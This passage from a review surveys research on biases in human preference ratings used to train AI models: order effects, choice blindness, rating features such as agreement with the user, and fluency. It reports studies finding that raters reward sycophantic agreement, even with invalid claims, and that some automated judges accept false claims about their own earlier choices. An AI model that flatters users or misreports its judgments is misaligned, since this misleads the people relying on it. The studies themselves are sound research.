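where $\gamma$ is the advantage of coming first. With two equally strong models and a $\gamma$ of 0.4, whichever comes first wins 60% of the time. If a platform randomises the order, each model comes first about half the time and wins about half the votes. A preference for fluent text doesn't cancel in this way, because the fluent response remains fluent wherever it appears.

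### Preferences formed during the task

Since context affects ratings, raters may not have a preference before someone asks them for one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations do not record an existing preference. Sometimes people have no opinion and answer because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. At other times, they form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

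One person in Ghafouri and colleagues' data scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive, and that the score depended on which description came to mind. Of 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange clearly different scores, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they had selected these cases for inconsistency, the figures don't show how common either type is among ratings in general. They also used the content of the exchanges to tell the two types apart, so their finding that trivial exchanges produce non-attitudes is partly true by definition.

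Wording strongly affected some judgments of harm. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons of equivalent prompts, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. These annotators were judging prompts, but Wu cites work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display also shifted the preferences annotators gave for RLHF.

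Inconsistent choices can still be informative. If someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, one can treat that as a weak preference for A, equivalent to a score difference of 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when people weigh legitimate considerations differently from one occasion to the next. They object when the person had no preference, or when the choice varies with something a model should not learn, such as the order of the responses.

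The best reply to their argument is that statisticians can already separate preference from context by adding terms to the model for each annotator's habits and each item's peculiarities. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that an annotator's response that carries no information needs different treatment from one that depends on framing, and that a single model of noise doesn't distinguish the two.

The reply works only for contexts that vary. *DIAL* explains that whether analysts can estimate order effects depends on the design of the comparisons, and the same is true of the effects of instructions. Analysts can measure the difference between two sets of instructions if half the raters see each set, but if everyone sees the same set, they can't separate its effect from what raters would otherwise prefer. Even when they can measure the difference, they need an independent way to check the answers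 to tell which instructions produced better judgments.

A constructed judgment can also be unbiased. Someone who has never thought about which of two proofs is correct can work it out on the spot. But the judgment may be biased if the rater bases it on salient features, such as tone, when the question is about something else.

### The choice-blindness experiment

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their recorded choice. The method comes from earlier experiments on "choice blindness". People picked the more attractive of two faces, but the experimenters swapped the faces, so people explained their choice while looking at the one they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps.

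Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person picked the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses from a public RLHF dataset. For half of the pairs, they then explained their choice on a new page that showed only one response. Four times per person, this page showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as their selection.

Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed an answer with the claim that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

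That case is striking but not typical. Wu used language models to compare each explanation with the two responses, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the participant had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown after the swap | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9% |

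More explanations matched the original choice than the substituted response, so many participants seem to have remembered something about their reasons. Only an explicit objection counted as detection, so some participants may have noticed the swap without being counted. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a later questionnaire.

The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that raters lack real preferences than the 9% figure suggests, because the swaps took place after people had chosen and so can't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The choices may have been close, though, since they matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Someone who sees little difference between two answers has little reason to remember which one they picked. The experiment is better evidence that a plausible written reason doesn't reliably indicate that a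 vote records what the rater chose, or why.

Automated judges responded differently. Wu falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the other response. When the models could see their earlier reasoning, nine of them accepted the claim in at most 1.5% of cases. Without that reasoning, four of the 15 accepted it much more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

To study the consequences for training, Wu simulated label flips in the full dataset of 160,800 pairs, without using flips from the human participants, and trained two small reward models on the result. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses in one model, and flipping about 33% halved it in the other. Yet in the more sensitive model, flipping 10% lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping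 30% lowered it by 4.5.

Random flips shrink the better response's lead without immediately reversing it, which helps explain why accuracy falls so slowly. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the better of two responses, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39 in the Bradley-Terry model. If 30% of the labels flip at random, the better response still wins (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 62% of the time, and its lead shrinks to 0.49. The lead disappears only when 50% of the labels flip. A developer who checks only how often the reward model picks the right response could miss most of the effect of the flipped labels.

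Flipping the preference labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu chose this test because automated judges were more likely to accept a false claim about their choice when their preference was weak. The human participants picked a winner without rating how strongly they preferred it, so the experiment does not show whether weak preferences also made people miss swaps.

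As the labels became less reliable, the reward model also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. The flips were random, so this increase did not require raters to like length more.

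## Which features predict raters' choices

Wu's participants sometimes praised a response they had rejected, so raters' own explanations are unreliable evidence of what influenced them. Researchers instead look for patterns across many choices. They can list features in advance and test which ones predict the response raters choose, use a program to find the features, or record where people look as they read.

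A feature can predict choices without causing them. In the earlier example, accurate answers used bullets more often. When only one answer had bullets, a rater who ignored layout and always picked the accurate answer would still pick the bulleted one 70% of the time. A feature can also sway people who never notice it, as position seems to have done with the stockings.

### Regression on listed features

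Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4, a language model, compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

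Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The researchers assumed beforehand that most weights are close to zero, which keeps chance patterns from having much effect on the estimated weights.

The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Each feature had only a small effect on its own. The strongest, with a weight of 0.24, shifted the probability by about 6 percentage points, so raters would choose a response with that feature over an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. Weights add up, so raters would choose a response with three features of that strength over an otherwise equal one with none of them 67% of the time.

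Raters were more likely to prefer responses that were truthful and responses that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, although its exact rank changed with the set-up. These results control only for the 23 features on the list. GPT-4 also judged truthfulness by reading the responses, so any falsehood it failed to detect would count as truthful.

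A later analysis of conversations between users and models compared human preferences with those of 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured responses that supported their stance, and disliked responses that acknowledged the model's limits. Advanced models used as automated judges, such as GPT-4-Turbo, gave more weight to correctness.

How much a feature affects ratings can also depend on the rater. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies regression to more than 7,500 conversations. Users whose prompts were more toxic gave toxic responses higher scores.

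Comparing the averages of chosen and rejected responses is simpler than regression but can hide a feature's effect. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and refusals hardly distinguished the two groups. If raters reward refusals of dangerous requests and punish refusals of harmless ones, the two effects can cancel in the average.

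### When agreement is an error

A rater who rewards a response for agreeing with the user is not biased if the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took the validity of the user's claim into account. They sampled conversations from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and graded each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 examples, the model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

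| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Without the ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The gap also depended on what the user had claimed:

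| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is therefore defensible, but the figure for invalid moral claims on Arena is harder to defend. The gap on Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

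A regression tries to control for other features, but these gaps don't. Arena voters may dislike a response that challenges the user because it also lectures them or refuses the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' roles matter too, since Arena voters are real users picking what they personally prefer, while the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF only imagined that they had written the requests. The researchers also warn that rewarding agreement with valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

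An experiment by Sharma and colleagues is a more direct test, because the user was always wrong. For each of 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers chose between a response that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. The test was demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeable responses per misconception and used a reward model to select the best. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so those who chose the agreeable response probably did so because they missed the falsehood rather than because they enjoyed flattery.

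### Discovering features automatically

Researchers who list features themselves can test only the ones they think of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to find differences between paired responses, then checked which ones predicted the response raters chose.

The program first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It subtracts one response's list from the other's to get the difference $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$. A sparse autoencoder then compresses this difference and tries to rebuild it. In outline:

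$$z = \text{top}_K(W e_\Delta), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = D z$$

The matrix $W$ turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 feature values, $\text{top}_K$ sets most of them to zero, and $D$ rebuilds the difference from the remaining values. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to make the rebuilt difference $\hat{e}_\Delta$ as close as possible to the original.

On average, only four features per pair stay active. In a batch of 100 pairs, the program calculates 3,200 feature values and keeps only the 400 strongest. With so few values, the autoencoder does best if each feature captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response having a list when the other has none. The sign of the value shows which response has the feature. This step doesn't use the raters' choices.

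The features are only numbers at this stage, so a language model describes how the responses differ in five pairs where a feature is strong. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if the second model's labels correlate reliably with the feature's values.

Last comes a separate regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta)$$

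Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is its weight, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell_\Delta$ stops a feature from getting credit merely because longer responses have it more often. But length is the only control, so two overlapping features can both get credit for the same choices.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate between pairs where response A has the feature and pairs where B has it. They assigned the labels A and B at random, so an effect of −31 points means, roughly, that the response with the feature wins 34.5% of the time and the other response wins 65.5%. On this scale, the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found would be about 12 points.

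### Seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to Arena, HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, PRISM, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. In Community Alignment and PRISM, annotators talked with models about values. The Reddit data contain pairs of forum comments in which the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results mostly concern taste, and a strong preference is not necessarily a bias.

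A dataset can show that a feature predicts raters' choices only if its responses differ in that feature. PRISM drew on 21 models, and its responses differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model, instructed to write four responses with diverse values, so its responses differed more in content.

Raters preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting across datasets, but most preferences were specific to one dataset. A language model labelled 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets so that the same features could be compared in all of them. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. The datasets differ in their raters, prompts and sources of responses, so the comparison doesn't show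 which of these causes the reversal. PRISM's organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where jokes are more likely to annoy people.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a similar method and also finds a preference for informality on Reddit. In its data from the askacademia forum, people generally preferred concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1, as an automated judge, favoured longer, more formal ones.

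In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. The examples suggest that annotators rejected them because sustainability was beside the point. When someone asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event, the annotator preferred a response that described suitable clothes to one that suggested renting or thrift shopping to be eco-friendly. Hostility to the topic is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even where it matters.

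An average can also hide disagreement between annotators. The largest effect the researchers found in the same dataset was for responses written as prose, which did 48 points worse than responses with lists. But when they estimated a separate weight for each annotator, the weights varied widely around the negative average, and by the model's estimate, 18% of annotators preferred prose.

### How much the discovered features explain

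The discovered features scored 0.672 on average at predicting raters' choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

The low figure for HH-RLHF is surprising because the 23 listed features of Sharma and colleagues predicted raters' choices on the helpfulness part of that dataset nearly as well as a large reward model did. One possible reason is that the autoencoder is given only the responses, and judging whether a response agrees with the user requires knowing what the user said. None of the 24 features that Movva and colleagues describe for HH-RLHF concerns agreement with the user's beliefs. However, adding the prompt to the embeddings did not improve predictions, which is evidence against this explanation.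 The two studies also used different measures of accuracy and different selections of prompts.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons annotators in Community Alignment wrote for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This suggests that the program often finds differences people are aware of. In the remaining 40%, the features may not have influenced the choice, or the annotator may have been unaware of them or left them out of a brief comment.

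### Votes against refusals

Refusing a request had the strongest effect on Arena, lowering a response's predicted win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response typically declined a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Responses that avoided sexual content also did worse, by 14 points, and this effect remained when the researchers left out every pair that contained an explicit refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests did worse, by 14 points.

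To test how the Arena votes affect a reward model, the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the winner. They then trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on other questions did not change reliably.

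In Wu's simulation, randomly flipping about 16,000 labels barely lowered accuracy. A thousand labels can matter much more when they all train the model toward the same behavior. Even so, the corrected model got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

The same 1,000 reversals also changed the Arena ranking. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. The reversals assume that refusing was right in all 1,000 cases, which is the researchers' judgment, not the voters'.

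### Where raters look

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used eye-tracking to record what 24 people read in pairs of responses from a public dataset. Participants read and rated each response in turn, then picked the better one.

Participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. However, the labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, not from the participants' own choices, so the comparison doesn't show whether gaze predicts choice. The rejected responses were also shorter, so participants may have had more time to reread them. A program that estimates reading times from the text alone gave a smaller difference in the same direction, which suggests some of the effect comes from the wording.

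Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether a person's gaze predicts their own choice. They asked 59 crowdworkers to question language models about unfamiliar topics. In 695 tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side while a webcam estimated where they were looking and the website recorded their mouse movements. Reward models given only the text predicted about 55% of choices, barely better than guessing, perhaps because the answers seldom contained errors that a newcomer would notice. Adding the gaze and mouse data raised this to 64%.

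That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the predictions on. Removing the mouse data hurt the predictions more than removing the gaze data did. People have to scroll through long answers, so the mouse data also show how far they have read. Gaze was more useful for short answers.

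On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answers. A rater can therefore miss an error near the end of a long answer, even one they would have recognised if they had read it closely.

Studies of images report similar accuracy. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, used the gaze of 30 people to predict 68% of their choices between AI-generated images. About a second before deciding, participants shifted their gaze towards the image they would choose, so gaze may partly reflect a preference that is already forming, not just the attention that leads to it. The time someone spends on a response also doesn't show which of its features held their attention.

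The table below collects the main results. Numbers for discovered features are changes in win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Feature | Direction | Dataset | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's beliefs | Preferred | HH-RLHF | Listed features, Sharma and colleagues |
| Agrees with an invalid moral claim | Strongly preferred on Arena, only slightly preferred in HH-RLHF, slightly rejected in Community Alignment | Three datasets | Graded agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
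| Refuses the request | Rejected (−31) | Arena | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | Rejected (−21) | Arena | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Preferred (+19) | Arena | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
| Goes along with violent or illegal requests | Rejected (−14) | HH-RLHF | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
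| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | Rejected (−14) | HH-RLHF | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
| Direct, practical suggestions | Preferred (+36) | Community Alignment | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
| Prose instead of lists | Rejected (−48) | Community Alignment | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
| Informative answer of several sentences | Preferred (+44) | PRISM | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
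| Neutral, formal tone | Preferred (+9) | PRISM | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
| Informal language or slang | Preferred (+7) | Reddit comments | Discovered features, Movva and colleagues |
| More reading time per word | Slightly higher for rejected responses | OASST-ETC | Eye-tracking, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues |
| Gaze and mouse movements | Predict 64% of choices, against 55% from text alone | 695 side-by-side comparisons | Webcam and mouse tracking, Chang and colleagues |

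## Fluent and complex language

Patterns in raters' choices can't show whether smooth prose itself sways them, because well-written answers may also be better in other ways. Experimenters can test this by changing the wording, or even just how the text is printed, while keeping the claims the same. Psychologists have done so for decades, though mostly with single sentences and student essays.

### Three meanings of fluency

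"Fluent" can mean that a text is grammatical, that it is easy to read, or that it has a polished, learned style. "You no take this with aspirin" is ungrammatical but easy to understand. "Avoid concomitant administration of acetylsalicylic acid" is grammatical and sounds learned, but is hard for many people to read. "Don't take this with aspirin" is grammatical and easy to read, but doesn't sound learned.

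Rating instructions differ in which of these qualities they cover. A template in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses one score from 0 to 5 for both how naturally a response reads and how easy it is to follow. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives an automated judge narrower instructions. The judge must not penalize a response for sounding casual or unacademic, or for making false claims, and must declare a tie when both responses are fully fluent.

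Most psychological research on fluency is about processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read. This depends on the reader as well as the text. A pharmacist, for example, may find the technical version of the aspirin warning easy to read.

### From ease to judgment

Suppose someone reads the sentence "Osorno is in Chile" in clear, dark print. They recognise the words quickly, and the sentence feels easy to read. Clear print, simple words or a familiar claim could all have caused that feeling, and people are better at noticing it than at identifying its cause.

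According to the usual account, the reader then attributes the ease to whatever the question brings to mind. Readers take it as a sign that they have seen the sentence before when asked whether they have, that the sentence is true when asked about its truth, and that the writer is competent when asked about the writer.

The account also predicts that the effect should disappear when readers realise that a page is hard to read because the printer is running out of toner, since they then have no reason to hold the difficulty against the writer.

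### Truth judgments

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements that are easier to read seem truer. They asked 229 students to judge 32 statements about which country a city is in, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones reliably more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

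The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and a recent attempt to find it failed. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies, one preregistered. They varied colour contrast and tested whether a sudden switch from faint to clear statements would make the clear ones seem truer. Neither affected truth judgments. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation did make them easier to process. After combining their results with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

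Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and there is much more evidence that it makes statements seem truer. Dechêne and colleagues combined 70 studies in 2010 and found an effect of 0.49 standard deviations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) analysed 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

But repetition doesn't isolate fluency, because it can raise belief in two ways, which Unkelbach and Stahl separate in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*. A repeated claim is easier to process, but people may also remember having read it and treat that as support. The larger effect of repetition is therefore only partly evidence about how ease of processing affects belief.

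If the effect carries over to ratings of AI outputs, it would favour popular misconceptions, which raters have often seen before, over unfamiliar truths. It can't be overwhelming, though, because the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment usually preferred responses that corrected misconceptions to responses that endorsed them.

A hard-to-read font might help raters catch errors by making them think more carefully. Alter and colleagues found that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the text was in such a font, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that the finding has been difficult to replicate.

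### Needlessly long words

Complex language makes a text harder to read, but it might also impress people. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) surveyed 110 Stanford students, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The paper then tested in five experiments whether this works.

In the first, 71 students each read an excerpt from a graduate school application and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either every noun, verb and adjective or only every third one with its longest synonym in a thesaurus, where one fitted. He combined each decision with the student's confidence in it to give a score from −7 to 7. The original essays averaged 0.67, those with every third such word replaced averaged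 −0.17, and the most complex versions averaged −2.1.

The replacements may have made the essays clumsy, so two other experiments avoided this problem. One used published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and the other replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. The last two experiments kept the words and changed how they looked on the page.

| Text and number of students | What students judged | Easier version | Harder version |
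|---|---|---|---|
| Application essays, original or with long synonyms (71) | Admission, −7 to 7 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, with his name given (39 with the next row) | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, author unnamed | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract, simplified or original (85) | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Essay in a clear or difficult font (51) | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
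| Essay in normal or faint, streaky print (27) | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Students gave higher ratings to the easier version in every experiment except the last, in which they could see that the printer was low on toner. The fluency account predicts that they would then disregard the difficulty of reading, but they rated the author of the faint essay as more intelligent, so they seem to have overcorrected.

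Each experiment is weak evidence on its own. Oppenheimer treats the main results as statistically significant, but under the usual two-sided tests his figures give p-values of about 0.09 for the overall comparison of application essays, 0.06 for the Descartes translations and 0.10 for the font. A test for a steady decline across the three versions of the application essays gives a p-value of about 0.04. The results are all in the direction he predicted, which adds some support, but the samples were small.

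The evidence that ease of reading explains the effect of long words is even weaker. When Oppenheimer accounted for how difficult students found the text, the effect shrank in all three experiments on wording, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the application essays. Students may also have penalised long words because they suspected the writer was trying too hard.

The experiments also do not show that readers are wrong to mark down complex writing. Oppenheimer cites a study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words in their assignments had higher admissions-test scores and exam grades. If that holds generally, long words are a sign of ability, and readers who treat them as a bad sign are biased. But long words chosen for precision may indicate something different about the writer than long words chosen to impress. Oppenheimer limits his conclusion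 to needless complexity, and warns that experts may react differently because they find their own jargon easy to read.

The experiments suggest that a scholarly style could lower an AI response's rating by making the response harder to read. Scholarly and easy prose may therefore have opposite effects on ratings, even though people call both "fluent".

### Lectures

Smooth delivery can also impress a lecture audience. In a 1973 study, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor pose as an expert, Dr. Myron Fox, and give a lively lecture full of contradictions and invented words. The educators and clinicians who heard it mostly rated it favourably. But no other audience heard the same material delivered badly, so it isn't clear whether the raters were responding to his manner, his supposed credentials or something else.

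In a 2013 study by Carpenter and colleagues, students watched a recorded explanation in which the instructor either spoke smoothly or stumbled and relied on notes. Those who saw the smooth version expected to remember more of it, but they did no better when tested. The result applies to written answers only by analogy, because text has no counterpart to a speaker's voice and eye contact.

### Fluency as a learned cue

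The best argument against calling these effects a bias is that ease of processing can be a useful sign of truth. An event usually has one correct date and many incorrect ones. People who write about the event tend to repeat the correct date more often than any particular wrong one, so the correct date becomes more familiar and easier to process. Someone who trusts that ease may be right more often than someone who guesses.

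If people learn from experience to link ease with truth, different experience should change that link. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) first replicated the usual finding that people judge statements true more often when they are easier to process. In a second experiment, participants went through a learning phase in which ease was associated with falsehood. Afterwards, they judged easy statements true less often than difficult ones. In a third, participants learned the reversed link through colour contrast, then applied it to statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before.

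Unkelbach and Stahl similarly concluded that repetition automatically makes statements easier to process, but that people can change what they infer from this ease.

That adaptability has limits. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, also trained people to associate ease with falsehood. The usual link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition rather than colour contrast, and people who learned the reversal with colour contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. This conflicts with Unkelbach's third experiment. If Silva and colleagues are right, raters who learn to distrust one kind of easy text may still trust another. Relearning the link also takes feedback, which raters of AI outputs often lack.

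It is also unclear how well ease of reading indicates truth when people don't already know the answer. In other experiments, people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but found no such difference when they didn't know whether the statements were true. The ease seems to have come from believing a statement, whether or not it was true. Ease would then be least useful as a sign of truth when raters don't know whether an output is correct, and raters who hold a misconception might find it easy to read.

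### Factual and grammatical errors in model answers

Few of these experiments involved anything like an AI output, but an early study of AI answers directly compared errors of fact with errors of language. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. (A different Wu ran the choice-blindness experiment.) Some versions contained false claims. Others gave correct information but imitated an English learner who made spelling or grammar mistakes. Half of the versions were about 100 words long and half were about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't follow the instructions.

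For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a made-up mix of yoga and flute-playing. The answer with grammar mistakes gave sensible advice about exercise, sleep and food.

Two groups picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. One was 377 American crowdworkers, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering. The other was 20 people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji call them experts, although they weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. The scores use the same scale as Arena's.

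| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Graduate raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

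The crowdworkers scored answers with major factual errors 10 points above answers with grammar mistakes, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%, almost a tie. The graduates scored the answers with grammar mistakes 216 points higher, a win rate of 78%. The crowdworkers also scored a long answer with major errors above a short correct one, while the graduates did the opposite.

The crowdworkers seem to have missed or disregarded many false claims while still noticing bad grammar. Compared with the correct answer, answers with major factual errors scored 270 points lower with the graduates but only 66 points lower with the crowdworkers. Answers with grammar mistakes scored 54 points lower with the graduates and 76 points lower with the crowdworkers. Careless clicking alone can't explain this difference between the groups, because random votes would shrink all the gaps between versions, and the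 gap for grammar did not shrink.

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate factual errors more favourably than grammatical ones. This describes the two automated judges better than the human ones. GPT-4 scored answers with major factual errors at 861 and answers with grammar mistakes at 771, and Claude-1 scored them at 979 and 904. Both human groups preferred an answer with one minor factual error to one with grammar mistakes, but that may be reasonable if the error is an invented name and the grammar is poor throughout.

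The raters had to choose the better answer overall, so they could reasonably give language some weight. In a second test, the researchers asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, crowdworkers gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers with major errors 955. Asking about accuracy separately did little to help them tell true from false, which suggests that they weren't checking the claims, or couldn't, rather than knowingly trading accuracy for style.

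The graduates' judgments of language and accuracy may have influenced each other. They scored answers with grammar mistakes 104 points lower on accuracy than the correct version, although both gave correct information. They also scored answers with major factual errors 99 points lower on language than the correct version, although both were fluent. But the graduates made only 200 comparisons, or about 33 for each version, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also wrote the versions as separate answers, so they sometimes differed in their advice as well as their mistakes.

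### When almost every answer is fluent

Wu and Aji had to tell GPT-4 to make language mistakes. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the models it tested made few grammar errors even when users' prompts were full of them, so raters will seldom have to weigh language mistakes when choosing between answers, the way Wu and Aji's raters did.

When nearly all answers are fluent, clumsiness can be stronger evidence of an error than fluency is of correctness. If 2% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones are clumsy, as in the earlier example, clumsiness lowers the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to 40% (a likelihood ratio of 0.67). But only one answer in 40 would be clumsy, so this would rarely help a rater.

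If all AI answers are equally fluent, the effect of fluency on ratings depends on what raters compare the answers with. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond to how easy something is to process relative to other things, rather than to its absolute ease. If raters compare each answer with the last few they read, fluency should stop affecting their judgments. But they may instead compare it with everything they have read, including many badly written texts by people who didn't know their subject, and then every AI answer could still seem more credible than it should.

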